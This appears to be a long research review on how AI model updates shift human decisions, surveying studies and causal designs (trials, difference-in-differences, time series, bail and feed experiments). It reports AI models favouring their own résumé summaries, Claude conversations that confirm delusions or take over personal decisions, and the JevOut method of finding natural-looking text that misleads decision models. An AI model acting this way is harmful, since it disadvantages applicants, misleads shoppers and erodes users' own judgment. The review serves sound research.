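A shift changes the most decisions when the cutoff is near the average, where many scores are close together. But the number of cases that pass rises by a larger percentage when few passed before. A fraud team whose cutoff flags 1% of transactions would have 30% more to review after an update that barely changed the average score.

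If the program instead accepts a fixed share of cases, such as the top 10%, raising every score equally does not change any decisions. Decisions change only if the update raises some scores more than others. If it raised the scores of half the applicants by 0.1 standard deviations and left the rest alone, about 10.9% of the first half would pass, compared with about 9.1% of the others. The overall pass rate would still be 10%, so a company that monitored only that rate would not notice the change.

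### Screening models that favour AI-written text

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that a model can prefer résumé summaries it wrote itself, which could affect a fixed shortlist in this way. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was common, and had several models write a new version of each opening summary. The same models then chose between the versions. After the researchers accounted for measured quality, GPT-4o favoured its own summaries over the human ones by 82 percentage points.

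To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had ten résumés, two for each of five candidates, one with the human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model chose four résumés from each pool. With no preference, it would have chosen two of each kind on average. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

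The preference was weaker and less consistent between models, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced its 82-point preference to 61 points. Letting GPT-4o vote with two small models that had little such preference reduced the preference to 30 points. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found a similar preference for AI-written product descriptions, although the models favoured GPT-3.5's only slightly. Both studies measured test choices, so they do not show how many real applicants or sellers have gained or lost.

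### Text that changes a model's decision

A model that searches the web or receives another model's summary may read text that should not affect its decision. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how much such text affects models' decisions, an effect they call *passive exposure*. They gave eight models 24 everyday organisational decisions, such as whether to check something once more, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. Before some of the decisions, the models read a passage about either failures or reliable performance.

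Without a passage, the models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time on average. Passages about failures lowered this by about 25 percentage points, and passages about reliable performance raised it by about the same amount. The effects varied by model. A passage about failures lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 50% to almost zero, but such passages hardly affected Gemma 4, a small model from Google.

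Becoming more cautious after reading about failures may be reasonable. To test for mistakes, the researchers asked five of the models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, which gave every task one correct answer. They then added reviews about matters outside the requirements, such as packaging. Reviews that criticised the correct product or praised a competitor more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice.

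Which product a review discussed mattered more than what the review said about it. Praise for the wrong product raised its probability of being chosen by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17. An auditor who checked only whether retrieved text was favourable would therefore misjudge its influence.

A small shift in one model could pass to another without either producing an error message. Suppose a model that writes summaries begins to include a critical review of the wrong product in an additional 5% of its summaries. If the model that reads them responds as in these tests, wrong choices would rise by about 0.9 percentage points (0.05 × 17), or roughly 9,000 per million decisions.

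Reminding the models to critically evaluate the text reduced the effect of passages about failures by about 37%, but did not reduce the effect of favourable ones. The reminder also made the models more cautious when they had read no passage, which accounts for part of the reduction. Zheng and colleagues suggest extracting the relevant facts first and passing only those to a fresh model for the decision, but they have not tested this.

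All these results come from constructed tasks in which the passage came immediately before the question, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a long search. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) searched for natural-looking background text that would mislead four decision models. For each model, it found such text for most of the choices the model had initially made correctly, including choices of which software tool to use. This shows that natural-looking text can mislead these models, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary text does.

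### Product listings and shopping agents

Some shoppers now ask AI agents to choose products for them, which gives online sellers a reason to look for text that influences models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to study these agents. Three models each chose one of eight products in categories such as mousepads and toothpaste. Another model then rewrote the title of one product, using only its real features, and the agents shopped again.

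The rewritten product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages combine a few large gains with many small changes. In three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model, the change was not statistically significant. One new mousepad title, which added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front, raised the product's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 but only 5.3 with Claude.

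An update to the agent could matter more than a new product title. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same products, one fitness watch's and one washing machine's shares of purchases each fell by about 25 percentage points. A different office lamp and a different toilet paper also became the most popular. The preview version had slightly avoided products in the top row of the page, while the release favoured them. The purchases were simulated, but sales at a shop whose customers all used this agent could have changed overnight even if its products and prices stayed the same.

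In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for signs that sellers had already adapted their text to AI. They collected more than six million listings from Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers, and had GPT-5 mini decide whether to select each one. They then trained a smaller model to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text.

The difference measures how much information, in bits, the text provides about the decision. Half the decisions in the researchers' balanced sample were selections, so a prediction made without the text gives either outcome a 50% probability. Text that raises the predicted probability of the actual decision from 50% to 80% provides log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68 bits, and text that raises it to 100% would provide one bit.

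Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 provided an average of 0.645 bits of information about the decision, and later ones provided 0.143 bits more. That increase is roughly equivalent to raising the probability a model typically gives to the actual decision from 78% to 86%. The later listings were therefore easier for a model to judge, but not necessarily more likely to be selected. The researchers found no significant change for human readers.

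The measure rose soon after ChatGPT's release, then declined, and rose again after ChatGPT became able to search live listings in October 2024. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* describes this as the market adapting twice. The timing fits that account, but Frey and Ethayarajh caution that they cannot determine the cause from their data. AI-written text alone does not seem to explain the change, because the measure rose by only 0.019 bits when they had GPT-5 mini rephrase older listings.

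The study used real Etsy listings but hypothetical decisions to select or pass, and it did not observe AI agents buying anything. Its closest measure of real transactions was the number of customer reviews, a rough indication of sales. Among newer listings that GPT-5 mini selected, each additional bit was associated with 82% more reviews, but only 15.5% more after the researchers accounted for the seller and the listing's age. At the adjusted rate, the average increase of 0.143 bits corresponds to about 2% more reviews.

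## Estimating the effect of a model's behaviour on decisions

To learn how much an update changed people's decisions in real use, a researcher has to compare those decisions with an estimate of what people would have decided under the old version. Study designs differ mainly in where that estimate comes from. This table ranks them by how well they can show cause and effect, strongest first.

| Design | What stands in for the missing decisions | What has to be true |
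|---|---|---|
| Randomised version trial or holdout group | Decisions of people assigned at random to the old version | Neither group's version affected the other group |
| Difference-in-differences | The change among people who did not get the update | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend, extended forward | The trend would have continued, and nothing else happened at the same time |
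| Logs or reviews compared by version | Behaviour of people who used an earlier version | The same kinds of people used both versions in similar circumstances |
| Asking people afterwards | People's own sense of what the advice changed | People know what influenced them and report it accurately |

A highly ranked study can still be uninformative about some questions. For example, a small randomised trial with hypothetical money may be less informative about real pension choices than a good comparison of two countries.

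### Version trials and holdout groups

In a version trial, a company gives the new version of a model to a random half of its users and the old version to the rest, over the same dates. A *holdout group* is a smaller random share of users who stay on the old version after everyone else has moved. In both designs, news, seasons and prices affect the two groups alike, so they don't bias the comparison. A holdout can also run for months, so the company can see whether an effect grows or fades. But if the company releases three updates in that time, the holdout measures only their combined effect.

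The company should assign versions by person rather than by conversation, because someone who alternates between versions can carry advice from one into the other. It should also analyse everyone it assigned, including people who stop using the model. Otherwise, if the new version drives away cautious savers, the remaining users will take more risk on average even if the model changed no one's decisions.

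The trial also has to record decisions, which OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did not. A model's supplier often can't see what people do after a chat, but a pension provider that builds on the model can. The provider may therefore be better placed to run the trial, if the supplier still offers the old version.

Real conversations matter because a model can behave differently in them than in an audit. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to split a £97 prize between the winner and a malaria charity, it gave the charity everything in all 20 attempts. When it discussed the same choice with participants and suggested an amount to donate, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers did.

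The main obstacle is the number of people required. In the running example, an update raises the share of people who choose option A from 56.5% to 58%. An 80% chance of detecting this shift requires about 17,000 people per group, by the same formula that gave 1,530 answers per version for detecting the shift in the model. That is 11 times as many, because the adherence of 30 percentage points shrinks the difference to 0.3 of its size, and the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

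If only 17% of each group uses the tool, as in the Sichuan hospital trial, the difference shrinks to about 0.26 points and each group needs about 590,000 people. A version trial can often avoid this problem. Both groups have the tool, and people don't know which version they have until they open it, so the researchers can limit the analysis to people who open it at least once. A trial that compares a tool with no tool can't do this, because the researchers can't tell who in the group without the tool would have used it.

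A holdout can be much smaller than the group that gets the update. When the updated group is very large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the holdout, which then needs about 8,600 people. A service with a million active users could therefore keep 1% of them on the old version and have about an 85% chance of detecting the 1.5-point change.

Researchers can also reduce the number of participants they need by first recording what people intend to do. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the amount that participants first planned to donate accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. Adjusting for a predictor this strong cuts the required sample by about two-thirds. But people may be more reluctant to abandon a preference they have just stated.

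### When only some decisions reveal their outcome

A trial can show that decisions changed without showing whether they improved, sometimes because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if it grants release. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure improvement despite this problem.

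A judge deciding on bail can make two kinds of mistake. A *false negative* is releasing without bail someone who then commits a new offence, and a *false positive* is requiring bail from someone who would not have offended. The court can count false negatives and *true negatives*, the people whom the judge released and who did not offend, but it cannot count false positives.

Suppose the judge sees an AI recommendation in a random half of cases. The share of defendants who would not offend if released is then the same in both halves, apart from chance. Each of those defendants is either a true negative or a false positive. If the recommendation raises the share of true negatives by one point, it must lower the share of false positives by one point. This gives

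**Change in wrong decisions = change in false negatives − change in true negatives**

The court can observe both terms on the right. The total number of mistakes stays unknown, but the change in that number does not.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on a defendant's age and criminal history. The scores feed into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain how the trial worked. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the scores and recommendation only when the number was even. These are the results they published for 1,891 first arrests:

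| Judge's decision and what followed | No recommendation (943 cases) | Recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, new offence | 22.38% | 21.31% |
| Released on a signature, no new offence | 52.39% | 53.06% |
| Cash bail | 25.24% | 25.63% |

False negatives fell by 1.07 percentage points and true negatives rose by 0.67, so wrong decisions fell by 1.74 points. The 95% confidence interval for this simple comparison runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5.5, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement when they used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for the details of each case.

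The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see them (standard error 2.0). The overall rate of cash bail barely changed, because some decisions became harsher and others more lenient. A court that tracked only the bail rate would have missed the tool's effect.

The same data can also be used to estimate what would happen if the algorithm decided alone, although nobody tried that. The algorithm produces a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. When the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, the court knows what that person did. When the judge required bail and the algorithm recommended release, the outcome of release is unknown, so the researchers calculated the result under the best and worst possibilities, which gives a range instead of a single number. The range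 was narrow enough to be useful here because the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, without clearly reducing the number of releases followed by an offence. The judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an offence. At lower values, the results were inconclusive. They also gave the same inputs to Meta's Llama 3, which was also harsher than the judge.

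These are interim results from one judge in one county. The method also defines a correct decision only by what would happen after release, so it counts bail as correct for a person who would offend with or without it. To study an update, researchers could use the same method to compare decisions made with two versions of a model, instead of decisions made with and without a recommendation. They would still have to assume that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case does not change how the judge handles the next.

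### How an experiment can change people's responses

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that second assumption. They point out that people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a risk score in only half of cases may prefer a routine that works without it, and may rely on it much more if it appears every time. In their model, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that differs from the judge's own view is

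**J = b + a × (share of earlier cases that came with a recommendation)**

where b is the judge's basic willingness to follow recommendations and a is how much that willingness grows with exposure. Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and following every recommendation would raise the bail rate by 20 percentage points. In a trial that shows the judge recommendations in half of cases, J is 0.4 and the measured effect is 8 points. If the court then adopted the tool for every case, J would rise to 0.6 and the effect to 12 points. The trial would have been run correctly and still have missed a third of the effect.

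A trial can also overestimate the effect of using a tool in every case. A judge or doctor can respond to only so many warnings, so each warning may have less influence if the tool produces more of them. People who get the tool in only half their cases see half the warnings, so each one may influence them more than it would in full use. People may also stop trusting a tool after seeing it make mistakes. An update that produces more warnings could therefore change how people respond to each one.

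Raji and Liu simulated these responses using the Wisconsin data. Changing how recommendations were spread among the simulated judges altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The tenfold figure comes from a group with only 154 cases. More importantly, the simulation assumed that judges respond in these ways. The results show how wrong a trial could be if people do respond like this, but not whether they do.

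The Wisconsin trial can't show whether seeing recommendations in some cases changes how a judge decides the others. Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected the next and found no significant evidence that it did. But their test depends on the order of cases, so it would miss a habit that a judge had formed after seeing recommendations in half of all cases and that affected decisions the same way in any order. Raji and Liu suggest randomising at two levels, so that some decision-makers see recommendations more often than others. The hospital trial in Sichuan did something similar by leaving some doctors out of the experiment.

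Randomising decision-makers instead of cases requires more data, because one judge's decisions tend to resemble each other. With m cases per judge and a correlation of ρ between decisions by the same judge, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as large. With 50 cases per judge and a correlation of only 0.02, the sample has to be about twice as large, so the 17,000 people per group in the running example become about 34,000.

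### Comparing places that change at different times

Companies often release a product in one country before another, so researchers outside the company can compare how decisions change in the two countries over the same period. They subtract the change in the country without the product from the change in the country with it. Albright used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study bail decisions in Kentucky.

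Suppose the share of people choosing option A rises from 56.5% to 59% in countries that get an update, and from 54% to 55% in countries that don't. The estimated effect is 2.5 minus 1, or 1.5 percentage points. The two groups can start from different levels, as long as they would have followed parallel trends without the update. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the update, though that can't prove they would have stayed parallel. The update must also not have affected choices in the countries that didn't get it.

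With many countries and weeks, researchers usually fit a regression:

**Y(c,t) = α(c) + λ(t) + β × Updated(c,t) + ε(c,t)**

Y is the outcome in country c and week t. Each country has its own level, α, and each week has a shift, λ, that all countries share. *Updated* is 1 in countries and weeks where people have the new system and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the new system. ε is everything left over.

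*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study Change.org, where anyone can start a petition. In October 2023 the site gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in Australia got it eleven weeks later. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the countries during the gap. Using a classifier they built, they estimated that more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated.

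The median petition grew by about 54 words, from 110, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. The average similarity between two petitions rose by 23%. Independent raters judged petitions to be better written and more persuasive when the writers had access to the tool.

The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days, a sign of strong support, fell by 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the tool may have made no difference, but a rise as large as the 1.5 points in the running example looks unlikely. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. These are effects of having access to the tool. The effect on people who used it could be up to about twice as large in either direction.

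Before the tool arrived, longer petitions with richer vocabulary tended to do better, so anyone scoring the new petitions on those features would have predicted more support for them. But once the tool could give any petition those features, the features became weaker predictors of success, and some became predictors of failure. An audit that forecasts decisions from a change in a model's wording could go wrong in the same way, because the link between wording and outcomes may have depended entirely on the effort of the people who wrote well.

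Corpus and colleagues offer three explanations. The tool may have improved the style of petitions but not their substance, readers may have suspected AI use, or writers may have felt less attached to petitions they had not written themselves, and so shared them less. The researchers can't tell from their data which of these explanations hold. They found that the number of people writing petitions stayed about the same, so an influx of less committed newcomers is an unlikely cause.

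The evidence from people who wrote more than one petition is weaker than it first appears. Among those who gained access between their first and second petitions, the share of petitions that attracted a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But second petitions also seemed to do worse among people who never had access, and did at least as badly among people who had access both times. People may be more likely to write a second petition when their first did unusually well.

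The main comparison also relies on a single control country, so anything that affected petitions only in Australia during those weeks would look like an effect of the tool. A second analysis that drew on New Zealand and India gave similar results. Before the launch, Change.org tested the tool on some users for 26 weeks. If those users were chosen at random, that test could have given better evidence than the launch did, but the researchers had to discard those weeks because they did not know which users had the tool.

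### When everyone gets the change at once

If an update reaches everybody on the same day, no comparison group remains. Researchers can then use an *interrupted time series*, which extends the earlier trend and measures how far the new data depart from it:

**Y(t) = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × After(t) + β₃ × (weeks since the change) + ε(t)**

β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the weekly trend before the change. *After* is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, so β₂ is the immediate jump. β₃ is the change in the weekly trend. If the share choosing A had been rising by 0.1 points a week and stood 1.5 points above that line just after an update, β₂ would be 1.5. The researchers have to know the date of the change, and a silent update does not provide one. They must also assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed on that date.

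Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, applied this design to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, for the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They separated "consumers", who had mostly asked questions in the first year, from "producers", who had mostly answered them. A site-wide average would have hidden most of the changes they found. At the release, consumers' weekly averages per user fell by 0.05 for questions and rose by 0.18 for answers, while producers' weekly average for answers fell by 0.22. The share of answers that the asker accepted as the solution fell by about 2 percentage points for consumers and rose by about 2 for producers.

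ChatGPT's release may not have caused the changes Kim and colleagues found, because Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers five days later and weekly data can hardly separate the two events. They acknowledge this and describe the changes as associated with the release.

Another problem with the grouping is that some people count as consumers because they happened to ask a lot and answer little in the first year. In the second year they would tend to drift back towards their usual habits, asking less and answering more, even if ChatGPT had not been released. Producers would drift the opposite way. Since the first year ended on the day of ChatGPT's release, the drift would begin that day and could look like an effect of the release. Repeating the analysis around a date when nothing relevant happened would show how large the drift is.

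The rise in the average number of answers per consumer is also partly due to less active consumers no longer answering. The 2,802 consumers who answered questions in both years gave an average of 2.77 answers before the release and 2.75 after it. Another 4,506 answered only in the first year, averaging 1.83 answers, and 611 answered only in the second, averaging 2.36. If those averages cover each whole year, the total number of answers from consumers fell from about 16,000 to about 9,100.

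### What conversation logs and reviews can show

Suppliers hold records of what their models wrote and how people replied. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning cases in which the chatbot could leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe", so the researchers did not have to read them.

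The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this problem. Moderate or severe potential for problems of any kind was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

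The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". Signs like these that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted or acted on a false belief appeared in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many people who regret a decision never return to tell the chatbot.

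The estimate could also be too high, because false positives matter more when an event is this rare. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 5,000 would produce a rate of 0.02% even if there were no real cases. The ratings were within one severity level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, that measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to those models, since the people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so the ratings would not have revealed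 the problem.

Logs would be much stronger evidence if the supplier had assigned versions at random. The supplier could then compare how often people on each version reported sending a message they regretted. The missing reports would matter less if users of both versions were equally likely to come back. Detecting a doubling from 0.018% to 0.036% would take about 130,000 conversations per version, but detecting a 10% relative increase would take about 9 million.

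Outsiders rarely have logs, so some use public reviews. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, to the app version current at the time of each review. They called a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars out of five. Negative reviews often compared the app with its past, in phrases such as "bring back old c.ai". Reviewers complained about content filters, login failures, advertisements and faults as well as the quality of conversation.

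The 0.3-star threshold is about the size of the average change between versions, so it does not single out unusual events. Chance could produce many of the shocks. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 stars and two versions have 50 reviews each, their averages will differ by more than 0.3 stars about a third of the time even if users like both equally. An app's version number also need not correspond to a version of the model, which the company can replace on its own servers. Munira and Manikonda did not follow individual users and say that they can't fully isolate the effect of an update. Reviews are most useful for suggesting what to test. They reveal changes that annoy people, but few people would write a review because a chatbot had begun to favour one pension fund slightly.

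### What people say about following advice

The simplest method is to ask people whether they did what the model suggested. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about a personal matter such as their health or career, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and 60% reported following the advice even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice did not improve people's well-being.

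The 75% includes people who already meant to do what GPT-4o suggested, such as see a doctor, so it doesn't measure how many people acted because of the advice. If 60% would have done the same thing anyway, the advice changed the behaviour of only 15%. The study was a randomised trial, but everyone counted in this figure received advice, so the randomisation can't remove that problem. People may also exaggerate how much of the advice they followed, especially when researchers ask. They don't seem to accept all advice, though. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons.

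Random assignment lets researchers check such reports against behaviour, as Maier and colleagues did with their £97 prize. Participants who had talked to the chatbot found it convincing, but they chose to donate £25.80 on average, compared with £30.40 among those who had no advice. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the advice may have made no difference or made people somewhat less generous.

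## Why outcome changes are hard to attribute to a model

Suppose a pension provider's chatbot runs on another company's model, and the share of savers who choose fund A has risen from 56.5% to 58% since the spring. To attribute the rise to the model, an investigator has to show that the model changed, that savers' decisions changed, and that the first change caused the second.

A model can change without affecting decisions, and decisions can change for reasons unrelated to the model. The model may now recommend fund A in 60% of its answers instead of 55%, while savers ignore the difference. Savers' decisions may change because fund A cut its fee, with no change in the model. Both may also change in the same month for unrelated reasons. If an investigator is 80% sure that the model changed, 80% sure that decisions changed too, and 80% sure that the two changes are connected if both happened,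 the chance that all three are true is only about 51% (0.8³).

A change in the model is usually the easiest part to check. In the running example, detecting it takes about 1,530 answers per version, while detecting a change in people's decisions takes about 17,000 people per version. Showing that the model caused the change in decisions doesn't necessarily take more people, but it requires a comparison that ordinary business records rarely contain.

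### Obstacles to showing cause

When a supplier updates a model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the investigator can only compare decisions made before and after the update, and has to assume that nothing else changed them.

That assumption often fails. Suppose share prices fall in the week of the update, and the fall alone would have moved one more saver in every hundred into fund A. If A's share rises by 1.5 percentage points, the update contributed only 0.5, but anyone comparing before and after would credit it with all 1.5. Statisticians call this mixing of causes *confounding*. Confounding can also hide an effect. If other news that week had also moved 1.5 savers per hundred out of A, the comparison would have shown no change. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that such problems may contribute more to the effects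 observed in social media studies than the thing being studied does.

People also change how they use a model once its answers change. Suppose an update raises the share of answers recommending A from 55% to 60% for an ordinary question. A third of savers find this pushy and, after a few weeks, start adding "compare the fees first", which lowers the rate to 45% for them. Across all savers, the model then recommends A in 55% of its answers (⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 45), as it did before the update. Sales of A may return to their old level, while an auditor who sends the model last spring's prompts still finds a five-point shift. Both measurements are correct, because the auditor has measured the response to a fixed question, while the sales figures also include the savers' reaction. *Just Ask for a Table* found in its tests that short additions to a prompt can matter this much.

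Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. An update might make the model recommend A ten points more often to savers under 45 and ten points less often to older ones. With an adherence of 30 points, three more of every hundred younger savers would choose A, and three fewer of every hundred older ones. If the two groups are the same size, the total doesn't change, even though at least 30,000 decisions per million do. Comparing age groups would reveal this, but the investigator has to think of age first. Someone who instead tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the savers, testing each at the usual 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even if the update did nothing.

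Interference can mislead even a randomised trial. Suppose fund A has room for only 565 of every 1,000 savers, and a trial gives each version of the model to 1,000 people. On the new version 580 people want A, and on the old one 565 do, so 1,145 people compete for 1,130 places. If the fund turns people away at random, about 572 savers on the new version get in and 558 on the old one. The measured rise is about 1.5 points, partly because savers on the new version took places from those on the old one. If the supplier gave everyone the new version, the fund would still be full at 565 per 1,000 and its share would not rise.

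All these comparisons require knowing which version each person used. None of the chatbot suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall scored disclosed this, and guessing the version from dates introduces errors. If an investigator assigns a fifth of the people in each group to the wrong version, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.2). The 1.5-point effect then looks like 0.9 points, and detecting it takes about 47,000 people per group instead of 17,000.

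### The Facebook feed experiment

Several of these problems arose together in a dispute over Facebook's news feed, where an algorithm selects and orders the posts each person sees. Like a chatbot, this recommendation algorithm can change without users knowing.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run during the 2020 US election in cooperation with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The study covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the rest on the ordinary algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other key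 attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the ordinary algorithm changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The published study did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021.

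Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied from 3 November until the experiment ended, or 51 of its 91 days, that gap would have been about 32% without them. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The 24% fall also comes from comparing periods before and during an election aftermath, so it could include the effects of other events.

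The random comparison is still fair despite the emergency changes. Both groups lived through the same election, and the difference between them is a good estimate of how the chronological feed compared with the algorithm Facebook was running at the time. But the result may not apply to the algorithm Facebook runs in ordinary months. Bagchi and colleagues go further and argue that the changing control condition affects the study's validity as well as its conclusion.

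*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the original researchers stood by their process and results. They said they had cautioned against reading the findings as simply as Meta did, and their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caution was sound, but readers could not learn from it that the ranking system had changed during the study.

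A full list of the emergency changes, with the dates on which each was active, could settle much of the dispute. A committee of the US House of Representatives received this list but never published it, and the public knows of only twelve changes, from a leaked memo. Meta withdrew some of the measures on 30 November or in early December, while the experiment was still running, and reinstated them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. With the full list, researchers could compare the two feeds separately for each period.

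A later experiment on the social network X is a reason to be careful about the finding that attitudes did not change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2). It also increased their emphasis on issues that Republicans consider important by 4.7 points. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on either measure among people who had been using it.

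Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. A study that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had. Similarly, when a supplier withdraws a chatbot update, the behaviour of users who have already opened an account or formed a habit may not return to its old level.

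Averaging all participants together would have hidden most of the effect on X. About 76% of them began on the algorithmic feed, and their small difference in political priorities was in the opposite direction, though it could easily be due to chance. Weighting the groups by size gives a difference of only about 0.4 points between the feeds. X in 2023 was a different platform from Facebook in 2020, so the experiment does not show that Facebook's algorithm changed anyone's views.

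### From a population to a person

Even a perfect trial can't show which of the 580,000 people per million who choose A with the new version did so because of the update. An investigator can at most estimate the probability that the update changed each person's choice.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a cause, given that both did happen. Here, it is the chance that someone who used the new version and chose A would have chosen something else with the old version. If p₁ is the share choosing A with the new version and p₀ the share with the old one, then

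**Probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁**

For the running example, that is (58 − 56.5) / 58, or about 2.6%. On this calculation, about 97 of every 100 people who chose A would have done so anyway.

The formula assumes that there is no confounding, which random assignment ensures, and that the update never leads anyone to abandon A, which is called *monotonicity*. A trial can't confirm monotonicity, because nobody makes the same decision under both versions. Without it, the 2.6% is only a minimum, and the maximum is 75%. The maximum requires all 435,000 people per million who would reject A with the old version to choose it with the new one, and 420,000 others to abandon it. That is very unlikely for a small update, but it is consistent with the two averages.

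The calculation also assumes that a person would always make the same choice with a given version, but a saver torn between two funds might choose differently on another day. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) extends the theory to choices that are partly random. If savers do not differ in any hidden way, the probability of necessity becomes 1 − p₀, or 43.5%, which is how often a person using the old version would choose another fund. Most of this figure reflects chance rather than the update, because a fresh conversation with the new version would also end in a different choice 42% of the time.

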